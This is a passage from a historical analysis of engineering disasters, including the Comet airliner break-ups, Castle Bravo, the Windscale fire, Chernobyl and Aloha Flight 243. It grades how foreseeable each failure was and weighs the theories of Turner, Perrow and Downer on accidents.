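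The belief was wrong because a cabin can be very strong in a pressure test and still have a short fatigue life. In a single overload, the metal at a highly stressed point can yield and pass some of the load to the metal around it, so a small area of high stress may do little harm. Under a long series of ordinary loads, however, fatigue starts in those small areas.

The company also did not know how high the stress at the corners was. It used few strain gauges, and it did not try to calculate the peak stress because it considered no available method reliable and preferred to trust its tests. After the crashes, Hall made an approximate calculation from published solutions for openings in a pressurised cylinder, which supported the high figure from the gauges. Engineers could therefore have found the problem with existing methods, although the court thought de Havilland had followed good practice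 and should not be blamed.

Some warnings preceded the crashes. In October 1952 a government committee drafted a requirement for military transport aircraft that included 10,000 repeated loads on the cabin. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 loads for civil aircraft and suggested that makers might have to design window frames and riveted joints for three times the working pressure. Four months before the Elba crash, the maker's test section cracked by fatigue at a window corner, though only after a reassuring number of loads. The FAA account's statement that the crashes had no precursors therefore seems too generous.

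The Comet best fits degree 4 on the five-step scale, in which designers know of a mechanism but underestimate its size. Its designers had considered cabin fatigue and thought their strength margin would protect against it. *Pressure-cabin Fatigue* (Walker, 1956) drew a similar lesson, that the fatigue life of cabins could be more critical than people had generally supposed. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety, Including a Compendium of Selected Structural Accidents* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) classifies the accidents under "unanticipated high local stresses", which describes what the designers missed more precisely than "fatigue" does.

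Degree 3, known but judged not to apply, is also defensible, because until about mid-1952 nobody involved had realised that fatigue might require more than the ordinary strength rules for cabins. Degree 4 is more accurate, because de Havilland gave protection against fatigue as one of its reasons for the extra strength. The choice affects any count of unforeseen failures, since the mechanism would be unforeseen in the broad sense only under degree 3.

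### Counting the losses by cause

Three Comets of the first model broke up in flight. The earliest was G-ALYV, which crashed in a violent thunderstorm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, exactly a year after the Comet's first passenger service.

| Break-up | Deaths | Official finding |
|---|---|---|
| Calcutta, May 1953 | 43 | Storm gusts or the pilot's handling overstressed the aircraft |
| Elba, January 1954 | 35 | Fatigue of the cabin |
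| Naples, April 1954 | 21 | No definite cause; the explanation for Elba appears to fit |

The cause of the Naples crash is uncertain because the wreckage lay in water about 3,300 feet deep. According to Hansard (1955), the record of British parliamentary debates, the minister told the House of Commons that the court could not say definitely what caused it. Fatigue is still by far the most likely explanation, because the two aircraft were of the same design and broke up in very similar circumstances.

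Fatigue caused two of the three break-ups (67%) and 56 of the 99 deaths (57%) if both Mediterranean crashes are attributed to it. The shares fall to 33% of the break-ups and 35% of the deaths if only Elba is counted, where investigators had physical evidence.

Some writers group the Calcutta crash with the others. Kobayashi and Terada say that people now believe it had the same cause, and the FAA account includes it in its discussion of short fatigue lives but notes that the official cause has never changed. The British court saw no sufficient reason to doubt the Indian finding. The aircraft was climbing to only 7,500 feet, where the outside pressure is about 11 psi. Even if the cabin had stayed at sea-level pressure, the difference would have been under 4 psi, less than half the normal load at cruising height. Cabin fatigue is therefore a poor explanation for the crash, but wing fatigue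 is harder to rule out because the Farnborough tests found the wing fairly weak too.

Comets of the first model also had take-off and landing accidents unrelated to cabin fatigue. Including the aircraft lost in those accidents would reduce fatigue's share of losses. Adding three, for example, would make it two in six. Fatigue's share of deaths would probably fall less, because accidents on or near a runway usually kill fewer people than a break-up at height.

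### New rules for testing and design

During the inquiry, the Air Registration Board announced that makers would have to test complete cabins in a tank. It also wanted at least two airframes of each new type tested, one for strength and one for fatigue. A British rule of July 1956 required repeated loads on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". The court also recommended that makers calculate stresses in more detail and use many more strain gauges.

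De Havilland promised to thicken the skin around the cabin and redesign the windows, which would lower the stress enough that small flaws would not be dangerous. The larger Comet 4 entered service in October 1958, the same month as the Boeing 707, its main American competitor.

The Comet was a "safe-life" design, meaning that its structure was meant to last for a set number of flights without significant cracking. In the late 1950s, airliner makers adopted "fail-safe" design, in which a damaged structure must also survive until inspectors can find the damage. They gave loads more than one path through the structure, so that if one part broke the others could hold, and added features to stop cracks from spreading.

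The Comet's cabin lacked crack-stopping straps, which shipyards had added to welded hulls a decade earlier. Wanhill and colleagues report a later analysis by the engineer Thomas Swift. He found that the cabin could have survived a long, easily visible crack midway between the cutouts in its frames, but not one along the line of the cutouts, where the Elba crack began.

These lessons spread slowly to military aircraft. The US Air Force had accepted the Boeing B-47 bomber on the basis of a 1950 strength test, and in early 1958 it lost four B-47s to fatigue within a month. Two had flown for less than 1,300 hours. The Air Force then began a permanent programme to manage fatigue across its fleet. In 1969 one of its F-111s lost a wing after a fatigue crack grew from an undetected flaw in the metal, and the Air Force began requiring designers to assume that a new aircraft already contained flaws.

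Civil regulators did not at first require full-scale fatigue tests for fail-safe designs. When they did, they exempted some new aircraft that used the same methods as types already tested. They have since ended that exemption, and manufacturers must now test derivative designs as well as original ones. A test on a new airframe still cannot reproduce all the effects of decades of service, such as the corrosion and many small cracks that caused the roof of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 to tear open in 1988.

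## Castle Bravo, Windscale and Chernobyl

Governments kept much of early nuclear technology secret, so it is harder to find out who knew what than for boilers, bridges or airliners. A physicist in one country could understand an effect that a reactor designer in another had never heard of. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, was more than twice as powerful as its designers had predicted. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale in England caught fire after its operators heated the core to release energy stored in it. In 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test.

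### The yield of Castle Bravo

The United States exploded the Castle Bravo bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, or 5 to 6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. (A megaton is the energy released by exploding a million tons of TNT.) The actual yield was 15 megatons, still the largest of any American test.

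The usual explanation is that the designers expected only the lithium-6 in the fuel to react, but the lithium-7 reacted too and more than doubled the size of the explosion. In their work on estimating very small risks, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg used this account as an example of a calculation based on an incomplete model. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider by injunction, cited their example in discussing whether the collider's safety argument might be as badly flawed.

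The lithium-7 explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call it false, although it appears in popular histories and in internal documents at Los Alamos, their own laboratory. Los Alamos scientists recalculated the test with modern computer codes and found that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield. Livermore, the other American weapons laboratory, independently got a similar answer. Bates and Chadwick did not publish the calculation, so outsiders have to rely on the agreement between the two laboratories. The finding is more credible because Los Alamos had little reason to reject a neat explanation when it had no replacement.

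Bates and Chadwick speculate that the real cause was other weaknesses in the original calculation, perhaps in how it described the materials, but they say that nobody may ever fully understand the error. Few documents from the time explain how the designers resolved it.

The lithium-7 reaction was almost unknown to science. The first paper to report seeing it came out in the same month as the test, and by July Los Alamos had raised its estimate of how readily the reaction occurs more than sixfold. But Bates and Chadwick think physicists should have expected the reaction by 1954, because they already had the relevant data on how the lithium-7 nucleus breaks up. That puts it on the border between degree 1 and degree 2. Of the effects involved in these three accidents, it was the closest to being unknown, but it seems to have made little difference.

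The excess yield fits degree 4 better, because the designers knew that the bomb would release an enormous amount of energy but got the amount wrong. The grade is provisional, since a mechanism that nobody has identified could belong anywhere on the scale. The case is a poor example of an undiscovered physical effect causing a disaster, but it still supports Ord and his co-authors' point, because experts trusted a calculation that was wrong by a factor of two or more.

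### Fallout on the islands and the *Lucky Dragon*

Radioactive fallout did most of the harm at Castle Bravo. The bomb stood on a coral reef, and the explosion drew pulverised coral into its cloud. The wind carried this radioactive debris east over inhabited atolls.

*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history written for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, reports that fallout reached several populated islands within hours. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The Americans evacuated Rongerik, Rongelap and Utirik atolls, but people on Utirik were still waiting to leave on 3 March, two days after the explosion. No other American nuclear test caused prompt harm to civilians.

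Ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat fishing outside the danger zone the United States had declared. All 23 crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

Fallout was a known danger, and the planners had tried to predict it. Nine hours before the explosion, forecasters issued a chart of the paths particles would take through the air. Analysts had also scaled up fallout measurements from an earlier surface explosion. The failure to protect the islanders therefore also belongs at degree 4. The unexpected yield made the fallout worse, but the same wind would still have carried some ash in the same direction from a bomb of the predicted size.

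Castle Bravo was a test rather than a machine in regular use, so strictly it falls outside the first generation as defined here. Anyone who includes it in a count should say so.

### How graphite stores energy

The two reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Each was a large stack of graphite blocks, known as a pile, with uranium fuel in channels through it. Fans blew air along the channels to cool the fuel. The graphite slowed the neutrons from the uranium, which made them more likely to split other uranium atoms and keep the chain reaction going.

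A fast neutron that hits a carbon atom in graphite can knock it out of its place in the crystal. The atom lodges elsewhere and leaves a gap. This takes energy, which remains in the graphite until the atom returns to a gap. In hot graphite the displaced atoms soon move into gaps, so little energy builds up. The Windscale piles ran cool enough that most of the displaced atoms stayed out of place.

If the graphite then gets warmer, atoms start to fall back into place and give off their stored energy as heat. This heat can free more atoms. Let s be the energy that a gram of graphite releases as it warms by one degree, and c the energy needed to warm it by one degree. The graphite goes on heating itself for as long as

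s > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that each gram of graphite releases 420 joules and that none of the heat escapes. Warming a gram of hot graphite by 1°C takes about 1.4 joules, so its temperature would rise by about 300°C. Such a rise is dangerous in an air-cooled pile full of uranium metal, which burns when it gets hot enough.

The stored energy is named after the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had predicted during the American wartime programme that neutrons would damage graphite in this way. But according to Sky HISTORY, the Windscale scientists did not know the energy would build up in their piles. They noticed it only once the piles were running. British scientists had worked with the Americans during the war, but a 1946 law stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with other countries.

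Stored energy at Windscale is therefore degree 2, known to science but not to the designers. Some of the British team may have heard about it from American colleagues and thought it unimportant, which would make it degree 3. It was unforeseen in the broad sense in either case.

### The heating that came before the fire

The operators' remedy was annealing. Every few months they warmed the graphite so that the energy would come out slowly, with all 35,000 canisters of fuel still in place. Damn Interesting's *The Windscale Disaster* explains that nobody had designed the piles or their instruments for annealing, so the temperature readings could mislead the operators. The energy also came out at a different temperature each time, successive releases needed more heat, and some pockets of graphite kept their energy.

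In 1957, despite these signs of trouble, the operators began annealing after every 40,000 megawatt-days of operation instead of every 30,000. The graphite therefore took a third more neutron damage between anneals.

For the last attempt, the operators shut down Pile No. 1 at 1:03 a.m. on 7 October, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*. They spent the day letting it cool and checking the thermocouples, the electrical thermometers in the core. They were ready to start at 7:25 p.m., and they turned off the fans and ran the reactor at low power to warm the graphite. The next morning the release seemed to be dying out before it had spread through the core, so they heated the pile a second time.

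Some thermocouples were not in the hottest parts of the core, and parts of the graphite were much hotter than the readings showed. By 10 October the core was on fire, and it released significant amounts of radioactive material that day and the next. A committee under the physicist William Penney met at Windscale from 17 to 25 October. It interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the published record of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

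People still disagree about what caught fire first. The official explanation is that a can of uranium burst and the metal inside began to oxidise, which produced more heat. Wikipedia's *Windscale fire* mentions a later report that the fire may have started in a cartridge of magnesium and lithium. These cartridges made tritium for hydrogen bombs and were not part of the piles' original design. The second heating could plausibly have triggered the fire in either case.

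The grade depends partly on which explanation is right. If a can of uranium burst, the accident resulted from the stored energy that the designers had missed. If a cartridge caught fire, it also resulted from the decision to approve the cartridges in the 1950s, when everyone at Windscale knew about the stored energy and the uneven annealing. The people who approved them were at degree 4, because they knew that the graphite could overheat but misjudged how hot it would get.

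*The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) credits the 1957 fire with helping to inspire probabilistic risk assessment, including the American study of the 1970s that estimated how often reactor cores would melt. Such a study could have helped the operators, who had a list of past annealing problems to work from, but it would have helped the designers much less, because they did not know about the stored energy and so would not have listed it as a hazard.

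### Why boiling raised the power at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and water flows through tubes around the fuel to carry away heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. When it boils, the steam is much less dense and absorbs fewer, while the graphite continues to slow them. This leaves more neutrons to split uranium, so boiling tends to raise the power, and higher power causes more boiling. In many other reactors, water slows the neutrons, so boiling tends to reduce the power.

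The strength of this effect determines whether anyone can control it. Physicists use reactivity, ρ, for the fraction by which the number of neutrons grows or shrinks from one generation to the next. A small fraction of neutrons, β, comes out late, typically seconds after the uranium atom splits. If ρ is less than β, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so the power rises slowly enough for people and machines to respond. If ρ is greater than β, the prompt neutrons are enough on their own, and the power grows roughly as

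P = P₀ e^((ρ − β)t/Λ),

where Λ is the time between generations. Suppose that β is 0.5%, ρ is twice that and Λ is a thousandth of a second. The power would then multiply by about 150 every second, until something such as the heating of the fuel slowed it down.

Soviet engineers had been measuring the effect of steam since 1973, when the first large RBMK started up near Leningrad. With fresh fuel and many extra absorbers in the core, steam slightly reduced the reactivity, by 0.22β. As the fuel burned up and the operators took the absorbers out, steam came to increase it by 5.1β. The designers had chosen the core partly to get more energy from each load of fuel, and that choice made the effect stronger.

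They had also underestimated it. In their analysis of a large pipe break, reactivity rose to 2β as the water began to boil and then became negative, so the reactor shut itself down. Later calculations, two of them made before the accident, gave an increase of 5β with no reversal. These figures come from the 1991 report of a Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, which is an annex to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7.

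The reactor seemed less dangerous in normal operation. At high power, other effects, such as the heating of the fuel, outweighed the effect of steam, so an increase in power tended to correct itself. The commission found no calculations or measurements for power levels below half of the maximum, and the accident happened at a much lower level.

### How the control rods could speed up the reaction

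Control rods contain material that absorbs neutrons, and operators push them into the core to slow the reaction. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, most of them go in at once. Each RBMK rod had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, which made the rod more effective when it came down again. But the graphite was shorter than the 7-metre-high core. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water at each end.

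1. A fully withdrawn rod starts to move down, and its graphite pushes the water out of the bottom of the channel.
2. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity rises in the lower part of the core.
3. The absorber enters at the top. In such a tall core the top and bottom can behave almost like separate reactors, so this does little at first to slow the reaction at the bottom.
4. As the rod continues down, the absorber reaches the lower part and the reaction slows.

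The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. If enough of them were partly inserted before the scram, their absorbers began to work at once and outweighed the effect of the graphite. Engineers measured this safety margin as an equivalent number of inserted rods. Research after the accident found that a scram strongly reduced reactivity when the margin was about 30 rods. With a margin of 15, the minimum the rules allowed, a scram inserted less than β of negative reactivity in the first six seconds. With a margin of 7, it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

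This fault was less severe in the earliest plans. A 1965 draft gave the rods absorbers 7 metres long, enough to cover the whole core. The designers shortened most of them to 6 metres in the technical design and 5 metres in the final one.

### What the designers knew and the operators did not

An accident at Leningrad had already shown some of the danger. On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel there ruptured and released radioactive material, after the operators had run the reactor with well under 15 rods' worth of margin. The official cause was a manufacturing defect, but a government commission examined the reactor's design and in 1976 passed on a recommendation for a faster shutdown system. No such system was built before 1986, and the Chernobyl staff were not told what had really happened at Leningrad.

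Engineers observed the effect of the rods directly in November and December 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. They also found it in the start-up tests of Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The institute responsible for the reactor's science warned that a scram at reduced power might increase reactivity, and that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until the new ones were ready, limiting the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely.

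The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about the effect and said restrictions would follow, but they never did. The IAEA report says people apparently forgot the matter. Many believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur. The chief design engineer's proposed limit was also too weak, because the operators could have followed it and still had a margin of only 3 to 5 rods.

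A letter to the plants was therefore not enough to inform the operators. Their instructions set a minimum margin of 15 rods, but the staff thought this was to help them keep the power even across a very large core. They did not know that a low margin made the effect of steam stronger or could cause a scram to speed up the reaction. No alarm warned of a low margin, and the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

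On the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, the staff at Chernobyl wanted to test whether a turbine that was slowing down could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. They planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat, but the reactor's power fell unexpectedly to 30, and they could raise it only to about 200. A gas that absorbs neutrons was building up in the fuel, so they had to withdraw nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor going.

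The water entering the core was also close to boiling. When the test began and the pumps powered by the turbine slowed, more of it turned to steam. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency button, and within seconds a power surge destroyed the reactor.

### The account of 1986 and the revision of 1992

Soviet scientists presented their explanation to foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986, in *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986). They described the effect of steam but blamed the accident mainly on an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the staff. They did not mention that a scram could raise the power. The IAEA's advisory group found the explanation plausible and repeated much of it in its first report, INSAG-1. According to Nuclear Engineering International,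 Western nuclear professionals also emphasized human error, partly to reassure people about reactors at home.

Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the power surge from steam alone, and some suggested that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987. The advisory group revised its account five years later.

| Point at issue | Account of 1986 | INSAG-7 (1992) |
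|---|---|---|
| Running for long below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No rule forbade it at the time |
| Fall in power to 30 megawatts | Operator error | Cause unknown; possibly a fault in the control system |
| Switching off the emergency cooling | A violation | The chief engineer had authorised it, and it did not affect the accident |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown that follows a turbine stop | A violation; the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required it at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
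| Too few rods in the core | A violation | A violation, but the operators did not know why it was dangerous |
| Effect of the scram | Not mentioned | Probably a decisive contribution |

INSAG-7 still faulted the operators for breaking the rule on the safety margin and for changing the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It did not settle what started the surge, since the growth of steam, a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could each have done so in a reactor in that state. Correcting the rods alone might therefore not have made the reactor safe.

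Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, thought the revision was still too hard on his staff. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), he rejected the idea that the high flow of water had brought boiling down to the bottom of the core. He had gone to prison for his part in the accident, so he had a strong interest in the question, but several of the charges against the operators had already turned out to be wrong.

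The effect of steam belongs at degree 4 when judged at the date of design, because the designers knew about it but underestimated its size. The effect of the rods is harder to grade. The physics was elementary, but it is unclear when the designers first saw what it meant for their shortened rods. They may well have known by February 1977, when the chief designer proposed a change that would have offset the effect.

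For Unit 4 itself, degree 5 is the fairest grade for the rods, since engineers saw the fault in its start-up tests and let the reactor go into service anyway. The scale is based on what designers knew, so the operators' ignorance of the fault does not change the grade. The accident surprised them, but its mechanism was not unforeseen in either sense.

The speed of the repairs also suggests that the designers understood the problem. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, they announced extra absorbers for the core, a higher minimum margin and a new stopping point that kept each rod at least partly inserted. The redesigned rods no longer left a column of water beneath the graphite, and a new emergency system could act within 2.5 seconds.

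## What the cases have in common, and whether the failures could have been foreseen

Most of these disasters had a forerunner that somebody noticed. The table shows each mechanism's grade on the five-step scale, from 1 (unknown to science) to 5 (known and not acted on).

| Case | Degree | Precursor | Why testing missed it | How investigators found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | 4 or 5 for most explosions; 1 for caustic embrittlement | Visible corrosion and grooves; repeated tube collapses | A pressure test shows a boiler's strength on one day, not how fast it is weakening | Experiments and insurers' records |
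| Tacoma Narrows | 3 | Older bridges wrecked by wind; waves on the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge | Nobody tried a model in a wind tunnel before construction | Film and wind-tunnel models |
| Welded ships | 2 | Cracked welded bridges in Belgium | Steel tests used samples without a notch | Notched tests on plate from broken ships |
| Comet | 4 | A fatigue crack in the maker's test cabin | Earlier overloads had protected the test cabin | Repeated loading of a whole cabin; wreckage |
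| Castle Bravo (yield) | 4, provisionally | None known | The explosion was itself the test | Still unknown; new calculations point away from lithium-7 |
| Windscale (stored energy) | 2 | Uneven heating in earlier anneals | The energy built up only in service, and thermometers missed the hottest graphite | Committee of inquiry; what caught fire first is still in dispute |
| Chernobyl | 5 for the control rods; 4 for steam | Leningrad in 1975; start-up tests in 1983 | Tests did reveal the rods' effect; nobody had measured the effect of steam at low power | New calculations, after steam alone failed to explain the surge |

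When makers ran tests, they tended to leave out the condition that mattered, such as a notch in a ship's steel. This was not simply carelessness, because testers have to choose which conditions to reproduce, and if they share the designers' false belief, they can overlook the same condition the designers did.

In most of the cases, the first popular explanation was also wrong or badly incomplete, such as hydrogen for the boiler explosions and operator error for Chernobyl. A wrong explanation can lead to more deaths, as it did when the Comets went back into service. It also makes historical counts of causes less reliable, because investigators who stop at the first explanation record the accident under the wrong cause.

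Caustic embrittlement is the only clear example of degree 1 in the table. For nearly all the other mechanisms, somebody knew about the danger before the disaster, though often not the people who needed to know. Sociologists disagree about whether those people could reasonably have been expected to find out.

### Turner's unread warnings

Barry Turner, a British sociologist who studied disasters in the 1970s, thought that disasters incubate, with signs of trouble building up, sometimes for years, while people misread or ignore them. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) recounts that Turner found such warnings before the disasters he investigated and called these disasters "failures of foresight". If he was right, better organisation could in principle prevent them, although Turner admitted that this is often very hard in practice.

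The table mostly supports him, since every case except Castle Bravo has a known precursor. Recent failures fit as well. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Learning from failure* lists indifference to warning signs among the factors that contributed to several accidents, including the 2019 failure of a dam spillway at Toddbrook in England.

But an investigator who works backwards from a disaster will nearly always find something that looks like a warning. Suppose that ten of 1,000 new designs have a fatal flaw, and that nine of those ten behave oddly before they fail. If 30% of the sound designs also behave oddly, then 306 designs do so in total, and only nine of them fail. Investigators would find a warning before 90% of the disasters, even though a design that behaved oddly had only about a 3% chance of failing.

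Downer makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 after seals in a booster rocket failed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had argued that NASA engineers gradually came to accept the seals' poor performance as normal. Downer replies that a complex machine departs from predictions in many ways, so the engineers could not have known beforehand which departure mattered.

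His reply is less convincing when a warning is cheap to check. A 3% chance of losing a bridge is enough to justify paying for a wind-tunnel model. His reply is weaker still for Chernobyl, where engineers had seen the fault itself during start-up tests, not just an odd result.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some disasters have no meaningful warning at all. They happen when several small faults, each harmless alone, combine in a way nobody expected. Two properties of a system make this more likely:

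- **Complexity.** The parts affect one another in ways that are unfamiliar or hard to see. An autopilot is complex in this sense, while an assembly line is not, because its steps follow one another in a visible order.
- **Tight coupling.** One event leads to the next quickly and automatically, so people have little time to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because trouble in the sociology department is unlikely to spread at once to physics.

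Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which involved several faults that were each unremarkable. A blocked filter led to a loss of cooling water, and the valves that should have let more in were closed. A tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown they were closed. A relief valve then stuck, and another light showed its position incorrectly.

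The argument rests on the number of combinations of failures. A plant with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible sets of three failures, too many for anyone to examine. If each set independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the plant would have about a 15% chance of a disaster that year.

Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common. He thought such accidents were a small minority, and he did not count *Challenger* or Chernobyl among them. None of the cases in the table fits his description well. Chernobyl comes closest, because the rods, the steam and the low power made one another's effects worse, but engineers had already measured the effect of the rods. The poor fit is only weak evidence against Perrow, because historians of engineering remember these cases for a single striking mechanism, and textbooks are less likely to include an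 accident caused by a chance combination of stuck valves.

### Downer's false beliefs, and the roof of Aloha 243

Downer thinks that Turner and Perrow both missed a kind of accident. One part can fail for one reason, with no strange coincidence, and still surprise competent people because they held a false belief for good reasons. He calls these epistemic accidents and expects them to be more common in innovative designs. He also expects them to repeat until somebody corrects the belief, whereas the exact chain of faults at Three Mile Island might never happen again. The ships and the Comet fit this well, since the same mechanism caused another failure within months. But a repeated failure doesn't prove that the belief behind it was reasonable, since boilers also kept exploding from wedged safety valves.

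His own example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, the Boeing 737 had just reached 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot length of its cabin roof tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed with the other 94 people on board.

The roof panels overlapped by about three inches, and glue and three rows of rivets held them together. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains how the joint failed.

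1. Boeing meant the glue to carry the load from cabin pressure. The glue was hard to apply well, because it had to stay very cold until just before use and moisture could condense in the joint.
2. Where the glue had bonded badly, water got in and corroded the metal, which pushed the panels further apart.
3. The load passed to the rivets. The holes for their heads went through the full thickness of the outer panel and left a sharp edge, so fatigue cracks started at many neighbouring holes.
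4. The small cracks suddenly joined into one long crack.

Boeing designed the fuselage to withstand a tear in its skin of up to 40 inches. Metal straps divided the fuselage into squares about ten inches across, and a crack that reached a strap was supposed to turn, opening a flap of skin that would let the air out gently. Engineers knew that small cracks could form along a row of rivets, but Downer reports that they did not expect such cracks to grow from undetectable to 40 inches between two inspections.

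The tests seemed to confirm this. Boeing dropped two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as planned. The company also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it was designed for, and found no major cracks. The Aloha aircraft failed after 89,680 flights. It had spent 19 years in warm, salty air, while Boeing's test section was new, dry and properly glued. Downer concludes that nobody could have foreseen or prevented the accident.

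### What Boeing and the inspectors knew

According to the FAA, operators first reported corrosion in the joints in 1970. Boeing stopped using the design in 1972, after building 291 aircraft with it, and told airlines to look for corrosion. In 1974 it told them to look for fatigue cracks as well, before anyone had found one in service. Boeing had therefore foreseen the cracking, but not how suddenly the cracks could link up.

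*Boeing 737 Fuselage Structural Integrity Program* (1989), a paper on the repair programme, explains that Boeing had used the same kind of cold glue on the joint and on the straps meant to stop a tear. Reports of straps coming loose began in 1974. The joint and its backup shared a weakness, so a cautious engineer had reason to doubt that the skin would flap open safely.

By 1987 airlines had found cracks in four joints, including the right-hand counterpart of the one that later failed on Flight 243. Boeing issued an alert that proposed inspecting all the joints. The US Federal Aviation Administration made the inspection compulsory for only one pair, partly because those joints seemed most likely to crack and partly because of the work involved. It had also left the thin skin out of a special inspection programme, assuming that any damage there would be obvious.

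Aloha's own inspections were poor. As on the Comet, cabin fatigue depended on the number of flights, not the hours flown, and Aloha's aircraft made about one and a half times as many flights between their heaviest checks as Boeing had assumed. The airline did these checks every 15,000 flight hours, more often than the 20,000 Boeing recommended, but its flights averaged only about 24 minutes, so it made roughly twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin and popped rivets on almost every 737 in the fleet, and the airline scrapped two more aircraft. A passenger said she had seen a crack in the joint as she boarded but had told nobody.

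The NTSB's official finding, *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect the damage. The board split 4–1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*, and also criticised Boeing and the regulator.

Downer counters that American accident reports customarily assign blame and that any airline's maintenance looks messy under close inspection. Aloha said that it had complied with every order. These points give some reason to discount the board's choice of words, but two more scrapped aircraft suggest that Aloha's maintenance was worse than ordinarily messy.

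As with Fukushima, much of the disagreement arises because people judge the accident from different dates. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes*, a NASA-archived paper, confirms that the original design did not take linked cracks into account. The designers knew about fatigue but thought their straps would contain it, so the design belongs at degree 3 and the mechanism was unforeseen in the broad sense. By 1988, airlines and regulators knew that the joints corroded and cracked. They still did not fully understand how dangerous this was, but inspectors could reject a cracked joint without knowing how cracks link up. Downer's account therefore fits the designers of the 1960s much better than it fits the accident.

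Downer says he uses Aloha to illustrate his argument, not to prove it. He argues that epistemic accidents must exist, because some accidents come from false beliefs and even the best-tested beliefs can be false. That seems right, given enough machines and enough beliefs. The argument doesn't show how common these accidents are, and Downer does not claim that they are the majority.

### Why airliners became reliable anyway

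The safety record of modern airliners needs explaining if no test can prove a design safe. Downer's book *Rational Accidents* (2024) develops an explanation he sketched in 2010. Makers change their designs slowly and learn from each failure, so a new airliner benefits from what they learned from decades of accidents to similar aircraft. For example, they were slow to replace aluminium with composites because much of what they had learned about how aluminium ages would no longer have applied. On this view, airliners are reliable largely because of long experience in service, and tests alone could not have made them so.

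The Aloha accident suggests that tests can miss a failure when the test specimen lacks the defects that cause it. After the accident, the safety board recommended testing every airliner model to at least twice its expected life. Boeing had already done this with half a 737 fuselage, and another dry, well-glued section would presumably have passed too.

Downer also writes that no incident like Aloha has happened since, because engineers corrected their beliefs. But the learning was slower than this suggests. According to the FAA, a Delta Air Lines technician working on a Boeing 727 in 1998 happened to notice two exposed cracks nearby. Orders to replace parts of the 737's joints came only in 2002.

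Perrow had credited exotic new materials with making aircraft safer, while Downer treats them as a risk. Both can be right, since a new material can be better than the old one on average and still fail in an unexpected way. Downer's explanation also implies that a technology can't become reliable in the way airliners did if few similar machines are in service or if its accidents are too damaging to learn from.

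### Familiar bridges, stretched too far

Long experience with a design can also mislead engineers. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, both engineers, published *Structural accidents and their causes*, a study of 143 accidents. Sean Brady, a forensic engineer, describes the pattern they found in five groups of bridge failures: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and several box-girder bridges around 1970. Each bridge was of an accepted type. Designers had left some effect out of their calculations because it was too weak to matter in early, small examples. As they built larger or lighter versions, the effect grew until it brought a bridge down.

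One example is the Dee Bridge, which carried a railway over a river at Chester in England. Its designer, Robert Stephenson, was one of the most eminent engineers of his day. Single cast-iron beams were rarely longer than about 30 feet, so for longer spans builders joined several end to end and strengthened them with wrought-iron ties. The Dee Bridge's girders, at about 95 feet, were the longest of this kind.

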